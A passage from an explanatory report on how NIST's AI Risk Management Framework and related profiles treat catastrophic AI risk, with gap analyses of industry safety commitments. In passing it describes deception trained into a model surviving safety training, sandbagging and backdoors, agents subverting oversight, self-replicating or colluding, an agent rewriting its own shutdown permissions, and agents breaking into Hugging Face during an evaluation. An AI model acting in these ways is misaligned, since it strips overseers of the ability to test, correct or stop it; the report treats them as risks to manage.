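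If the tests confirm the danger, the developer plans a response under Manage 1.3. It might train the model to refuse such requests and filter its answers, or it might accept the risk. Under Manage 1.4, it also documents the remaining risk to companies that acquire the system and to end users. The people most likely to die in a pandemic fall into neither group, although NIST does include "affected individuals and communities" in its discussion of remaining risk in Part 1.

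The developer has another chance to notice a risk after release. Measure 3.1 covers regular efforts to find unanticipated and emergent risks, and Manage 2.3 covers responding to a previously unknown one. NIST suggests looking at how the system performs in use, but by then an attacker may have access to it. Measure 3.3 adds a way for users to report problems, but an attacker has no reason to report them. Switching the model off under Manage 2.4 helps only if the developer still controls every copy.

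Responsibility is harder to assign when another company builds a biology tutor on the same model. NIST says all the organisations involved share responsibility. It also acknowledges that developers often do not know how others will use their systems, and that the companies deploying them may not recognise risks particular to their own uses. Under Manage 3.2, the tutoring company monitors the model it bought. But it may assume the developer has already tested for help with weapons, while the developer may assume a tutoring product needs no such test.

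A developer that already worries about biological weapons can fit that work into the AI RMF at nearly every step, from choosing experts to planning for incidents, but the Core gives little help to one that has not thought of them. Ee and colleagues recommended in 2023 that NIST or the Frontier Model Forum identify the most important categories for frontier developers. This would help a company prioritize, but biological misuse would still need to be named somewhere. NIST went some way towards naming such risks in its Generative AI Profile, a July 2024 supplement to the framework.

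### The argument during drafting

NIST raised catastrophic risk early in drafting the framework. Its 2021 concept paper, in a passage that Barrett and colleagues quote, recommended attention to "low probability, high consequence effects of AI systems" and to aligning "ever more powerful advanced AI systems". The same paragraph ended with the aim of producing actionable guidance that many organisations could adopt. Version 1.0 mentions low probability and high impact only among several ways to describe a risk, and no longer mentions aligning more powerful systems.

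NIST gathered outside views on the framework by issuing a request for information, holding three workshops and taking comments on the concept paper and two drafts. In its reply to the request for information, the Future of Life Institute warned that a failure too rare to appear in training could still occur unacceptably often once millions of people used a system. It gave the example of recommendation algorithms that radicalise 0.1% of users, which would be 500,000 people on a service with 500 million users. The institute wanted NIST to pay more attention to the effects of more general AI systems after release, and to look for early signs of safety problems.

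Chaudhari made a broader case in June 2022, three months after NIST released its first full draft, in a post for the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank. FAI's *NIST’s Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks* (2022) urged NIST to make rare but severe events central to the framework. Chaudhari used COVID-19 to illustrate the cost of failing to prepare for them, and proposed that NIST account for unintended uses and misuses of AI systems. The post's examples included:

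- autonomous weapons that target civilians;
- cyberattacks or malfunctions in AI systems that support decisions about energy, transport or healthcare;
- a race between the United States and China to deploy AI cyberweapons without proper precautions.

The comparison with COVID-19 is a good reason not to ignore a risk just because it is unlikely, but it does not help an organisation decide which unlikely events to prepare for. The proposal about misuse is more practical, because if NIST had added a subcategory on misuse to Map, the developer in the example above would have had to consider attackers.

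Barrett and colleagues proposed much the same addition, with draft wording. They also suggested that organisations' risk assessments include factors that could lead to catastrophe. For version 1.0, they recommended only guidance that was clear, easy to check and likely to stay useful for ten years, and that would not impose unreasonable costs or limit beneficial innovation. They left harder subjects for later, such as measuring an AI system's potential to improve itself. FAI's post and Barrett and colleagues' paper contain almost the same sentence about what insurers and courts may expect of developers, so the two proposals were probably not independent.

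Barrett and colleagues last revised their paper in February 2023, a month after NIST released version 1.0. They welcomed its attention to society as a whole but found that NIST treated catastrophic risk more as a challenge for the framework than as a subject for detailed guidance, and the Core supports that judgement. NIST wanted a consensus document that applied to any AI technology and did not prescribe methods, which helps explain the lack of detail. An outcome about pathogens would have been irrelevant to most of the organisations it hoped to reach. But generality alone does not explain why NIST left out foreseeable misuse, since an outcome about that would have applied to nearly all of them.

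### The revision of version 1.0

The next version of the framework may not add anything on catastrophe. According to NIST's notice about the revision, the White House used its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST does not mention catastrophic risk in its summary of that instruction, so the revision could leave the recommendation to cease development unchanged.

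Of the three subjects, version 1.0 names only diversity, equity and inclusion. It does not use the terms "misinformation" or "climate change", although it refers to harm to the planet and includes environmental impact in Measure 2.12.

Removing the references to diversity could unintentionally affect frontier safety. Govern 3 is the category on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, but one of its two subcategories, Govern 3.2, covers who oversees AI systems and what their responsibilities are. The other, Govern 3.1, covers diversity of disciplines and expertise as well as demographics, and is one of the few parts of the framework that might give a developer a reason to put a biologist on the team. NIST could keep both ideas by deleting only the demographic language, but would lose them if it deleted the whole category.

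NIST's main page for the framework described version 1.0 as "being revised" in June 2026, and in late August NIST still described the revised version as "in progress". Neither page mentioned a public draft or a release date. Under NIST's numbering rules, a minor revision would become version 1.1 and a major one version 2.0, but NIST has not announced which this will be. In 2023, NIST also promised to review the framework by 2028 with formal input from the AI community. That review would be another opportunity to add misuse and catastrophic risk to the Core.

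## Profiles for generative, general-purpose and agentic AI

A profile changes what the AI RMF covers without changing the framework's text. It lists the subcategories that matter most for one technology or sector, sometimes ranks them, and attaches specific actions to each. Map 1.1, for example, concerns a system's purposes, users and possible impacts, and does not mention weapons. A profile can add an action to it, such as listing the ways an attacker could use the model to make a weapon, so that a company working through the profile will consider attackers.

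Profiles matter for catastrophic risk because the Core mentions neither misuse nor catastrophe, and NIST's revision may not mention them either. NIST has written a profile for generative AI. Researchers at UC Berkeley have written one for general-purpose models and another for AI agents.

### Twelve risks and 212 suggested actions

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), subtitled "Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile" and numbered AI 600-1, came out in July 2024 under an order from President Biden. In it, NIST defines 12 risks that models which generate text, images and other content either create or make worse:

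| Risk | What it includes |
| --- | --- |
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to information or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons |
| Confabulation | Confident statements that are false |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, and advice on self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks and unauthorised use of personal data |
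| Environmental impacts | Heavy use of energy and other resources |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, uneven performance, and outputs that are too alike |
| Human-AI configuration | Users' over-reliance on AI, aversion to it or emotional attachment to it |
| Information integrity | Misinformation and disinformation |
| Information security | Easier cyberattacks, and attacks on AI systems themselves |
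| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children, and intimate images of adults without their consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Data, models or software from suppliers that nobody has vetted properly |

The list is alphabetical and does not rank risks such as nuclear weapons and copyright by severity.

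Most of the document is tables of suggested actions. Each action belongs to a subcategory of the AI RMF and has a code and one or more tags for the risks it addresses. For instance, GV-1.3-003 is the third action under Govern 1.3, the subcategory that ties the amount of risk management to the organisation's risk tolerance. The suggested action is to write a plan, before developing highly capable models, for testing them periodically for dangerous CBRN and cyber capabilities. It is tagged "CBRN Information or Capabilities" and "Information Security".

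The 212 actions cover 49 of the framework's 72 subcategories. The 23 without actions include Map 1.5, under which an organisation determines its risk tolerances, and Manage 1.1, under which it decides whether to proceed. NIST explains that it drew on a public working group with four subjects: governance, pre-deployment testing, incident disclosure, and content provenance (tracing where a piece of content came from). NIST may add the missing subcategories later.

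The tags on the actions indicate where NIST and its working group put their effort. About 70 actions are tagged for information integrity, many of them because they deal with provenance, and 31 are tagged for CBRN. These counts don't measure how much good the actions would do.

NIST's April 2024 draft for comment, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), used asterisks to mark "foundational" subcategories. Organisations were to treat the actions under these as a minimum. The final version dropped both the asterisks and the minimum, so a company must decide for itself which of the 212 actions to take first.

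### From the CBRN entry to its actions

In 2024, NIST was fairly reassuring about the risk of AI helping people make CBRN weapons. It cited research in which large language models gave "minimal assistance beyond traditional search engine queries" to people planning biological attacks. An attacker would still need expertise, materials and infrastructure. NIST added that the effect of AI depends on what currently stops attackers. If they already have the information but cannot grow or handle a pathogen, a model that only supplies information will not help them much.

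The models in those studies are now more than two years old, so the results are weak evidence about current models. NIST also warned that specialised biological and chemical design tools might help people design new harmful agents in ways that text-based models could not. It recommended monitoring how much AI tools can help with weapons planning, and which relevant data and tools generative systems can access.

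The 31 actions with the CBRN tag are spread unevenly over the four functions:

| Function | All actions | Actions with the CBRN tag | An example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Govern | 58 | 13 | Involve national security professionals when a system may raise national security risks (GV-2.1-004) |
| Map | 39 | 4 | Document foreseeable illegal uses that exceed the organisation's risk tolerance (MP-1.1-004) |
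| Measure | 72 | 9 | Verify that the system properly handles requests for help with creating weapons (MS-2.6-006) |
| Manage | 43 | 5 | Review training data for CBRN information and remove it where appropriate (MG-3.1-004) |
| Total | 212 | 31 | |

These actions would substantially help the developer in the previous section that failed to notice its model could coach a novice through making a pathogen. Under GV-1.3-003, it would plan tests for CBRN capabilities before it started development. Under GV-2.1-004, it would involve people who know about weapons. It would check how the model responds to requests about weapons (MS-2.6-006) and whether users could get around its safeguards (MS-2.6-007). After release, it would keep monitoring for CBRN risks (MG-4.1-002). An employee who saw a well-substantiated danger to the public could report it with whistleblower protection (GV-2.1-005).

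The developer would still decide how much risk is acceptable. MP-1.1-004 covers only illegal uses that exceed the organisation's own risk tolerance, so a developer with a high tolerance has fewer uses to document. Under MG-3.2-009, the developer retrains or withdraws models that perform outside "defined limits", which it sets itself.

NIST brought part of its recommendation to stop development closer to the Core. GV-1.3-006 suggests re-evaluating risk tolerances to account for unacceptable risks. It repeats two of the three examples from Part 1 of the framework, but replaces "catastrophic risks are present" with "large-scale risks could occur", which also covers risks that are not yet present. GV-1.3-007 suggests that the organisation "devise a plan to halt development or deployment" of a system that poses an unacceptable risk. Both actions have the CBRN tag. However, a developer completes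 GV-1.3-007 by writing the plan, even if it never carries the plan out.

The tags can also mislead. When NIST issued the draft, it intended to put the final profile online so that organisations could search the actions by risk. A developer that looked only at the actions with the CBRN tag would miss several safeguards that could stop an attacker:

- filters that block harmful output (MG-3.2-005);
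- releasing a model in stages (MG-1.3-001);
- assessing the threat of model theft (MS-2.7-001);
- all four actions on switching systems off (under Manage 2.4).

Most of these have the tag for information security, and the filters have tags for harmful content. A developer worried about pathogens would do better to read the whole document than to rely on these tags.

### Loss of control and correlated failure

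The profile's 12 risks do not include loss of human control. NIST limited the profile to risks for which empirical evidence existed at the time, and did not consider "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI systems". NIST's final definition of "Human-AI configuration" is about how people react to AI, for example by trusting it too much, and not about control, although the name may suggest it.

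Under the same heading, NIST's April draft also included the misalignment of a system's goals and "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems". It described an experiment in which researchers taught a model to give deceptive outputs, and standard safety techniques then failed to correct it. NIST removed all of this from the final entry. The experiment was some evidence that developers may be unable to train deception out of a model, but it was not evidence that models become deceptive in ordinary training, because the researchers had put the deception there deliberately.

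Some of the remaining actions would help if a system escaped control. NIST suggests protocols for deactivating systems when necessary (GV-1.7-001) and regularly reviewed criteria for doing so (MG-2.4-004). But no action deals with whether a system might evade deactivation. The closest is MS-2.6-007, on ways around a system's safety measures, but it is tagged for CBRN and information security, so NIST probably had human attackers in mind.

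Leaving out loss of control was easier to defend in 2024 than it is after July 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face. NIST wrote in the profile that it would add risks as evidence for them appeared. The 2026 incident practices, which NIST wrote with the NSA and CISA, cover agents that evade their operators' controls, but they are a separate document, so a company that uses only the profile would miss them.

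NIST gives some attention to correlated failure. It warns of "algorithmic monocultures", in which many organisations rely on the same model for important decisions and so are vulnerable to the same failures. It also notes that foundation models, on which other companies build their products, can become single points of failure. In GV-1.3-005, NIST suggests maintaining a hierarchy of risks, possibly with special risk levels for monocultures, but it tags this action only for bias and homogenization. Under MP-2.2-001, developers identify whether other systems depend on theirs, which would be a useful first step towards finding out how many hospitals or power companies could fail together.

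### Berkeley's profile for general-purpose models

In 2022, before NIST finished version 1.0 of its framework, Barrett and colleagues proposed a profile for "cutting-edge, increasingly multi-purpose or general-purpose AI" in a paper that included sample guidance for all four of the framework's functions. They and others then wrote the profile and published version 1.0 of it in 2023.

Version 1.1, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), followed in January 2025. It added actions from NIST's Generative AI Profile and more material on several dangers. A university news item, CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*, called it the "first annual update", which suggests that the team planned to revise the profile every year.

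The Berkeley profile is mainly for developers of the largest and most advanced models. One of its stated aims is to prevent events with "systemic or catastrophic consequences at societal scale". Unlike NIST, its authors set a minimum. They identify 11 high-priority subcategories and expect every user of the profile to apply at least the guidance for those:

| Subcategory | High-priority step in the Berkeley profile | Actions in NIST's profile |
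| --- | --- | --- |
| Govern 2.1 | Take responsibility for the risk work that the organisation is well placed to do | 5 |
| Govern 4.2 | Report risk factors to people inside and outside the organisation | 3 |
| Map 1.1 | Identify reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses | 4 |
| Map 1.5 | Set risk-tolerance thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks | 0 |
| Map 5.1 | Identify whether the model could have significant, severe or catastrophic impacts | 6 |
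| Measure 1.1 | Use adversarial testing to find dangerous capabilities and vulnerabilities | 9 |
| Measure 3.2 | Track important risks even if nobody can measure them yet | 1 |
| Manage 1.1 | Check or update the high-priority steps when deciding whether to go ahead | 0 |
| Manage 1.3, 2.3 and 2.4 | Apply controls that reduce risk throughout the model's life | 7 |

The two subcategories for which NIST suggests no actions are central to catastrophic risk, because they cover how much risk a developer will accept and whether it goes ahead with a system. NIST touches on both subjects under Govern 1.3, where it suggests re-evaluating risk tolerances and setting minimum thresholds for approving deployment, but it lets the developer choose the tolerances and thresholds.

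An organisation achieves Map 1.5, an outcome in the Core of the AI RMF, by determining and documenting its risk tolerances, whatever they are. The Berkeley profile adds that the thresholds should prevent unacceptable risks. As an example, it quotes NIST's recommendation in Part 1 of the framework to stop when "catastrophic risks are present", and so connects that recommendation to a Core outcome. Under the profile, the executives in the previous section who tolerated a 1% chance of enabling a mass-casualty attack would have to reconcile that figure with NIST's advice, but they would still choose the figure themselves.

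**Map 5.1.** In the AI RMF, this outcome is no help with an impact that nobody has thought of. The Berkeley profile names six factors that could lead to significant, severe or catastrophic harm:

- correlated bias and discrimination;
- damage to social trust or democratic processes;
- correlated failures of robustness, where many systems break down under the same conditions;
- misuse with a high impact, such as for cyber or CBRN weapons;
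- the capability to manipulate or deceive people in harmful ways;
- loss of understanding and control of an AI system in the real world.

The list covers misuse, loss of control and correlated failure, the three main routes to catastrophe. Only one of NIST's six actions under Map 5.1 has the CBRN tag, and it is about prioritizing public feedback exercises.

Version 1.1 expanded the guidance on Map 5.1 to cover "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its real ability when developers test it for hazardous capabilities. It also added situational awareness, which roughly means that a model can use information about itself and its circumstances, such as signs that it is in a test. Together, these could make a dangerous model look safe in testing. Another addition is the possibility that developers cannot remove a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input.

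Under Measure 3.2 of the AI RMF, an organisation need only consider ways of tracking risks that are hard to assess. The Berkeley profile calls for continued tracking of the important ones, and gives data poisoning (an attacker tampers with training data) and mis-specified objectives as examples. A developer might put mis-specified objectives on its risk register, with a named person in charge and a date for the next review. The only action NIST lists under Measure 3.2 is to set up ways of identifying new risks, including by consulting outsiders.

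The two profiles differ most in how they treat risks that lack clear evidence. NIST waited for evidence before including a risk, while the Berkeley profile recommends that developers keep track of some risks they cannot yet assess. NIST's approach keeps a general document short and defensible. The Berkeley approach is safer for catastrophic risks, because the first clear evidence might be the catastrophe itself. However, a register full of vague possibilities can take up time that developers could spend on known dangers.

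Manage 1.1 of the Core bases the decision to proceed on whether a system achieves its purposes and objectives. The Berkeley profile also bases it on all the other high-priority steps, including the assessment of catastrophic impacts. It applies them especially to major stages of development or deployment and to major investments, so a developer would go through them before paying for a large training run as well as before release. Early in development, however, a developer may have little evidence except tests of smaller or older models.

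Govern 2.1 helps settle who should test whether the biology tutor in the previous section would help with weapons. According to Barrett and colleagues, an organisation should take responsibility for risk work when it has enough information and ability to act constructively, or has much more than others in the value chain. A frontier developer knows its model far better than a tutoring company does, so the developer would normally be responsible for the test.

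For the three Manage subcategories, the profile suggests controls such as independent audits, staged release and scaling models up in increments. It also recommends that developers document which controls they considered and why they chose the ones they did, and that they publish much of this documentation, for example in system cards, the reports that developers release alongside their models. Developers can withhold details that would help attackers, especially if auditors can see those details. Publication would let outsiders check some of a developer's reasoning, which is hard when a company says only that it uses the AI RMF.

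The Berkeley team also applied its draft guidance to new foundation models after their developers had built them, and published the results of this "retrospective test use" separately. Such a test can reveal guidance that is unclear or hard to apply, but it cannot show that the guidance would have changed a developer's decisions during training. The test was also not independent, because the team was evaluating its own profile.

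### A profile for agents

Version 1.1 of the Berkeley profile lists AI agents as a subject for future versions. In February 2026, UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published a separate *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* by Madkour, Newman and four colleagues. Agents share many risks with other advanced AI systems, but the launch notice, Bay Area Science's *Introducing the Agentic AI Risk Management Profile*, explains that their ability to act independently creates new challenges.

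PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reports the profile's argument that model-centred approaches cannot deal adequately with the risks from agents, which can make their own decisions and pursue sub-goals. A developer who tests a model by asking it questions and grading the answers may learn little about an agent that takes hundreds of steps, each harmless alone, with access to a company's email and servers. The danger depends on the agent's permissions and tools as well as on the model.

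The profile extends the AI RMF to several risks that NIST left out in 2024. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) lists some of them:

- agents that subvert human oversight;
- agents that replicate themselves;
- collusion between agents;
- misinformation that cascades through systems of several agents.

The first three are forms of losing control. The break-in at Hugging Face five months after the profile came out involved many agents, which suggests that the profile's subject was a good choice.

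Stanford Law School accepts that these risks are real but criticises the proposed controls. It argues that they "assume away the condition they are meant to address" and that the profile still relies on methods designed for single models, a tension the profile itself acknowledges. The title's example is a kill switch. Suppose a company lets an agent manage its cloud accounts, including the settings for who can shut down which programs. If the agent changes those settings, the company's off switch may no longer work. Controls that depend on an agent's cooperation are of little use if the agent subverts oversight.

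The criticism is much weaker for controls the agent cannot reach. A company could keep the power to shut down servers in a separate system that the agent has no credentials for, and require a person to approve any change to the agent's permissions. This is a form of least privilege, which NIST already asks for in the CSF. Least privilege becomes harder to apply as companies give agents more access so that they can do more work.

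### A profile for infrastructure operators

*Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a short paper dated 7 April 2026, proposes NIST's newest profile, on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The profile would cover both ordinary information technology and operational technology, the hardware and software that control physical equipment such as pumps and switches. ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists energy, water and transport among the sectors and invites interested parties to join a "Community of Interest" that will help shape the guidance.

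The profile will guide infrastructure operators, such as a water company that wants AI to control its treatment plant. NIST plans to suggest practices for operators to consider when they use AI, and to help them communicate what they need from a trustworthy system. A water company could use such guidance to keep an AI system from changing chemical doses without an engineer's approval, which might prevent a serious accident regardless of who developed the model.

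An operator has little influence over the earlier stages. It cannot decide whether a developer should train a more dangerous model or stop an attacker from using one to design a pathogen. It would also struggle to notice correlated failure, because it may not know who else relies on the same model. Operators could still put pressure on developers by refusing to buy systems that do not meet their requirements. This would work best if many operators set the same requirements, which a shared profile could help them do.

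### What a university profile can achieve

The Berkeley profile gives more explicit guidance on catastrophe than the NIST profile, but its force is limited because it comes from a university. Insurers or courts that expect developers to use NIST's guidance may not expect them to use Berkeley's. A developer accused of carelessness could point out that it had followed NIST's profile, which lets it choose its own risk tolerance and thresholds for approving deployment.

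The Berkeley profile is designed to be easy to adopt. It uses NIST's own subcategories, and a companion document maps its guidance to the EU AI Act and to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of promises by AI companies. The profile also suggests that evaluators and regulators use it to judge how far a developer has followed good practice. Because the subcategories are the same, NIST could adapt Berkeley's guidance for Map 1.5 and Manage 1.1, which have no actions in NIST's own profile.

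It is uncertain whether NIST will add loss of control to the Generative AI Profile. The White House has told NIST to remove references to misinformation and climate change from the AI RMF. The profile deals with misinformation at length and has a separate entry for environmental impacts. If NIST applied the same instruction to the profile, it would have to rewrite many of the actions on information integrity. The actions on CBRN weapons could mostly stay, and NIST could use the rewrite to add loss of control.

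All these profiles are voluntary, including the minimum in the Berkeley profile. NIST calls its actions "suggested" and expects organisations to decide which ones apply to them. A company can therefore say it follows a profile without disclosing which actions it took, and neither NIST nor Berkeley can penalise it for skipping those on catastrophic risk.

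## Mapping safety activities to outcomes to find gaps

If a company publishes what it does about risk, outsiders can match each activity to the AI RMF outcomes it serves and look for outcomes with no match. Unlike the CSF's comparison of current and target profiles, this form of gap analysis needs no target, so anyone can apply it to a company, a law or a set of promises.

The analysis has four steps:

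1. List the activities, such as "outside experts test each new model for help with weapons".
2. Assign each activity to every subcategory it helps to achieve.
3. Mark the subcategories that have no activity.
4. Decide whether each of these gaps matters.

The last step takes the most judgement. A subcategory may be empty because nobody does the work or because the list of activities omits it. Some gaps also don't matter for catastrophic risk. A developer that never assesses its models' environmental impact misses Measure 2.12, but that doesn't make it easier for anyone to start a pandemic. An activity may also fit none of the subcategories, which shows a gap in the framework.

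### OpenAI's work on GPT-4

*How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up* (Federation of American Scientists, 2023) is an early comparison of this kind. The federation took the steps OpenAI had described before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023 and sorted them by function, without claiming that OpenAI had used the framework. Map covered choosing which dangers to investigate. Measure included the work of more than 50 outside experts who had tried to make the model fail or cause harm. Manage covered OpenAI's efforts to correct the model, mainly by training it on people's ratings of its answers. The federation listed nothing under Govern.

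OpenAI's work therefore corresponded to three of the four functions, but the federation also reported that the released model still agreed to write a program that calculated attractiveness from gender and race. The Alignment Research Center, which had tested GPT-4 for dangers such as power-seeking, said the testing so far was insufficient.

The federation concluded that NIST's guidance gave no concrete standard for judging whether a developer's practices were "adequate". For example, NIST recommends that developers "regularly" evaluate the costs of failure when deciding whether to deploy a system, but doesn't specify how often, or what cost is too high. The federation thought the framework was deliberately open-ended, but still wanted NIST to develop metrics for each function, as well as shared facilities for testing frontier models.

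### Seven promises and 72 outcomes

Ee and colleagues worked at the level of subcategories, where gaps are easier to see. They mapped a set of voluntary commitments that the White House had announced in July 2023 on behalf of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They left out a promise to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, because it was too general and did not clearly address risk. They assigned the other seven as follows:

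| Commitment | Subcategories of the AI RMF |
| --- | --- |
| Test the security of models before release, using internal and external testers | Govern 2.1; Map 2.3 and 4.1; Measure 1.1, 1.3, 2.3 and 2.7 |
| Share information on safety practices and on attempts to get around safeguards | Govern 4.2, 4.3, 5.1 and 5.2 |
| Protect model weights against hackers and insiders | None |
| Let outsiders find and report vulnerabilities after release | Measure 3.1 and 3.3 |
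| Develop ways to identify AI-generated content, such as watermarks | Govern 4.2; Measure 2.9; Manage 3.2 |
| Report models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses publicly | Govern 4.2 and 4.3; Map 2.1, 2.2, 3.1 and 3.2 |
| Research societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy | Govern 4.2; Map 4.1, 5.1 and 5.2 |

The table contains 26 assignments to 21 different subcategories, because Govern 4.2 appears four times and two others appear twice. The commitments therefore cover 21 of the 72 subcategories (29%). They cover 5 of 19 under Govern (26%), 8 of 18 under Map (44%), 7 of 22 under Measure (32%) and 1 of 13 under Manage (8%).

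Measured coverage depends heavily on whether one counts functions or categories. The same commitments cover all four functions but only 11 of the 19 categories (58%), so a company that wanted to look thorough could count functions and truthfully report 100% coverage.

The result also depends on who makes the assignments. Ee and colleagues followed a note from NIST to its working group on generative AI when assigning testing and AI-generated content, but for the rest they interpreted short promises themselves. They did not assign the research on bias and privacy to Measure 2.10 (privacy) or Measure 2.11 (fairness and bias). An analyst who added both would get 23 subcategories (32%). Ee and colleagues also include Map 1 among the covered categories in a footnote but describe it as missing in the main text. The list supports the main text, and the difference matters because Map 1 contains the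 outcomes on a system's uses and on risk tolerance.

These uncertainties hardly affect the main finding that the commitments have little to do with managing the risks companies find. The only match under Manage is Manage 3.2, on monitoring pre-trained models, and it comes from the commitment on AI-generated content. Watermarking such content does not help a developer decide what to do about a model that can help someone make a pathogen.

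Ee and colleagues observed that the companies promised extensive testing but did not tie the results to any decision about deployment. A company could test a model, find that it helped with weapons, publish a warning and release the model the next day without breaking any of the seven promises. They suggested that future commitments, or regulation, should add:

- governance that supports a culture of managing risk (Govern 1, 2 and 3);
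- a review before deployment that takes test results into account (Manage 1 and 2);
- monitoring and incident response after deployment (Manage 4).

The gaps do not prove that the companies neglected this work. The commitments were brief, and Ee and colleagues did not think they were meant to be comprehensive. By the time they published their analysis in October 2023, Anthropic had a policy that specified stricter safety measures for more capable models. The mapping could not include that policy because it covered only the seven promises the companies shared, not each company's own activities.

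The commitment to protect model weights has no match in the AI RMF, and Ee and colleagues suggested the CSF as a better fit. Measure 2.7 of the AI RMF is related, but it covers only evaluating a system's security. In the CSF, the commitment would fit well under PR.AA-05, the outcome on access permissions. Ranking the seven commitments by how many AI RMF subcategories they cover would put this one last, although it is the only one aimed at preventing theft of the model.

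### Looking at the most important outcomes

A raw count of outcomes gives Map 3.1, on a system's potential benefits, the same weight as Manage 2.4, on switching it off. One remedy is to count only the outcomes that matter most for catastrophic risk. Ee and colleagues reproduced the priorities from the October 2023 draft of the Berkeley profile, which listed the same 11 subcategories as the later version. They did not compare the list with the commitments in full, but doing so is easy.

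The commitments cover four of the 11: Govern 2.1 (who is responsible for risk work), Govern 4.2 (whom the company tells about risks), Map 5.1 (whether it considers severe impacts) and Measure 1.1 (how it tests for them). That is 36%, only slightly above the 29% for the whole framework. All four help a company learn about a danger or inform others of it. The seven missing items include setting a risk tolerance, deciding whether to go ahead, applying controls and switching a system off. A company that meets only the four covered items could therefore understand a catastrophic risk well without doing anything about it.

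A new promise can also affect the two counts very differently. If the companies had also promised not to release any model that exceeded a stated limit on risk, they would have covered Map 1.5 and Manage 1.1. The raw count would have risen only from 21 to 23 of the 72 subcategories (32%), but the priority count would have risen from four to six of the 11 (55%). Seven promises about less important outcomes could raise the raw count much further while leaving the priority count at four.

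The Berkeley list is the judgement of one group of researchers, and others might choose different priorities. Ee and colleagues' use of it was not a wholly independent endorsement, since they discussed their paper with Anthony Barrett, who led the Berkeley work.

### The accord of September 2026

Three years later, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence added a second set of promises to map. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had joined the 2023 commitments.

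The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text of all four layers, as well as a promise to meet about standards. The mapping below is the author's own, based on that wording:

| Part of the accord | Subcategories of the AI RMF (author's own mapping) |
| --- | --- |
| Controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and that keep models from hacking | Map 4.2; Measure 1.1, 2.4, 2.6 and 3.1; Manage 1.3 |
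| An internal team that checks the controls and sees that problems are fixed | Govern 1.5 and 2.1; Measure 1.2; Manage 4.3 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Measure 1.2 and 1.3 |
| An independent committee of the board that oversees the rest | Govern 2.1 and 2.3; Manage 4.3 |
| Regular meetings of the companies to establish standards and best practices | Govern 4.3 |

"Alignment" here means roughly whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended. Some of the matches are loose. For example, Govern 2.3 is about the responsibility of executives, while the accord's committee is made up of board members who oversee those executives.

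By arithmetic, the accord covers 13 different subcategories, or 18% of the framework: four under Govern, one under Map, six under Measure and two under Manage. A raw count would therefore rank it well below the 2023 commitments. The priority subcategories give a more mixed picture:

| Priority subcategory | Subject | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Govern 2.1 | Responsibility for risk work | Yes | Yes |
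| Govern 4.2 | Reporting risks inside and outside the company | Yes | No |
| Map 1.1 | Uses and misuses | No | No |
| Map 1.5 | Risk tolerance | No | No |
| Map 5.1 | Severe and catastrophic impacts | Yes | No |
| Measure 1.1 | Testing for dangerous capabilities | Yes | Yes |
| Measure 3.2 | Tracking risks that nobody can measure yet | No | No |
| Manage 1.1 | Whether to go ahead | No | No |
| Manage 1.3 | Responses to the most important risks | No | Yes |
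| Manage 2.3 | Responses to previously unknown risks | No | No |
| Manage 2.4 | Switching systems off | No | No |
| Total | | 4 of 11 | 3 of 11 |

A more generous analyst could credit the accord with Map 5.1, because the accord names biosecurity and chemical threats, and with Manage 2.3, because the "issues" that companies promise to fix might include new kinds of risk. That would bring its total to five of the 11.

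The accord improves on the 2023 commitments mainly by committing companies to act on the dangers they find, which the earlier promises did not do. Companies promise to keep their models from hacking and to fix any problems that the internal team or the auditor discovers. However, the four layers do not require a company to fix a problem before it releases the model, or to cancel the release if it cannot. They also omit public reporting and the protection of model weights, both of which the companies had promised in 2023.

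Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI made both sets of commitments. If the 2023 commitments still hold, the two sets together cover 29 of the 72 subcategories (40%) and five of the 11 priorities. Neither set covers misuse, risk tolerance or the decision to proceed.

The companies could fill some of these gaps at their regular meetings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. But the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that the companies' meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Agreeing on how to test models is probably easier to defend in court than agreeing on when to stop training them, and a shared limit on risk would be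 closer to an agreement on when to stop.

### Quality and defence in depth

A mapping, like a bare list of CSF outcomes, doesn't show how well anyone carries out an activity. It records only that the activity exists or that somebody has promised it. The federation's article on GPT-4 is useful partly because it also reports what the testers thought of the tests.

A mapping also doesn't show whether safeguards would fail together. Ee and colleagues base their case for defence in depth on fields where failure is very damaging, the technology is complex and nobody can predict everything that might go wrong. They take three principles from nuclear power. Layers of protection should be independent, so that one event cannot defeat several of them, and diverse in design, in case one kind of equipment has a hidden flaw. They should also include backups.

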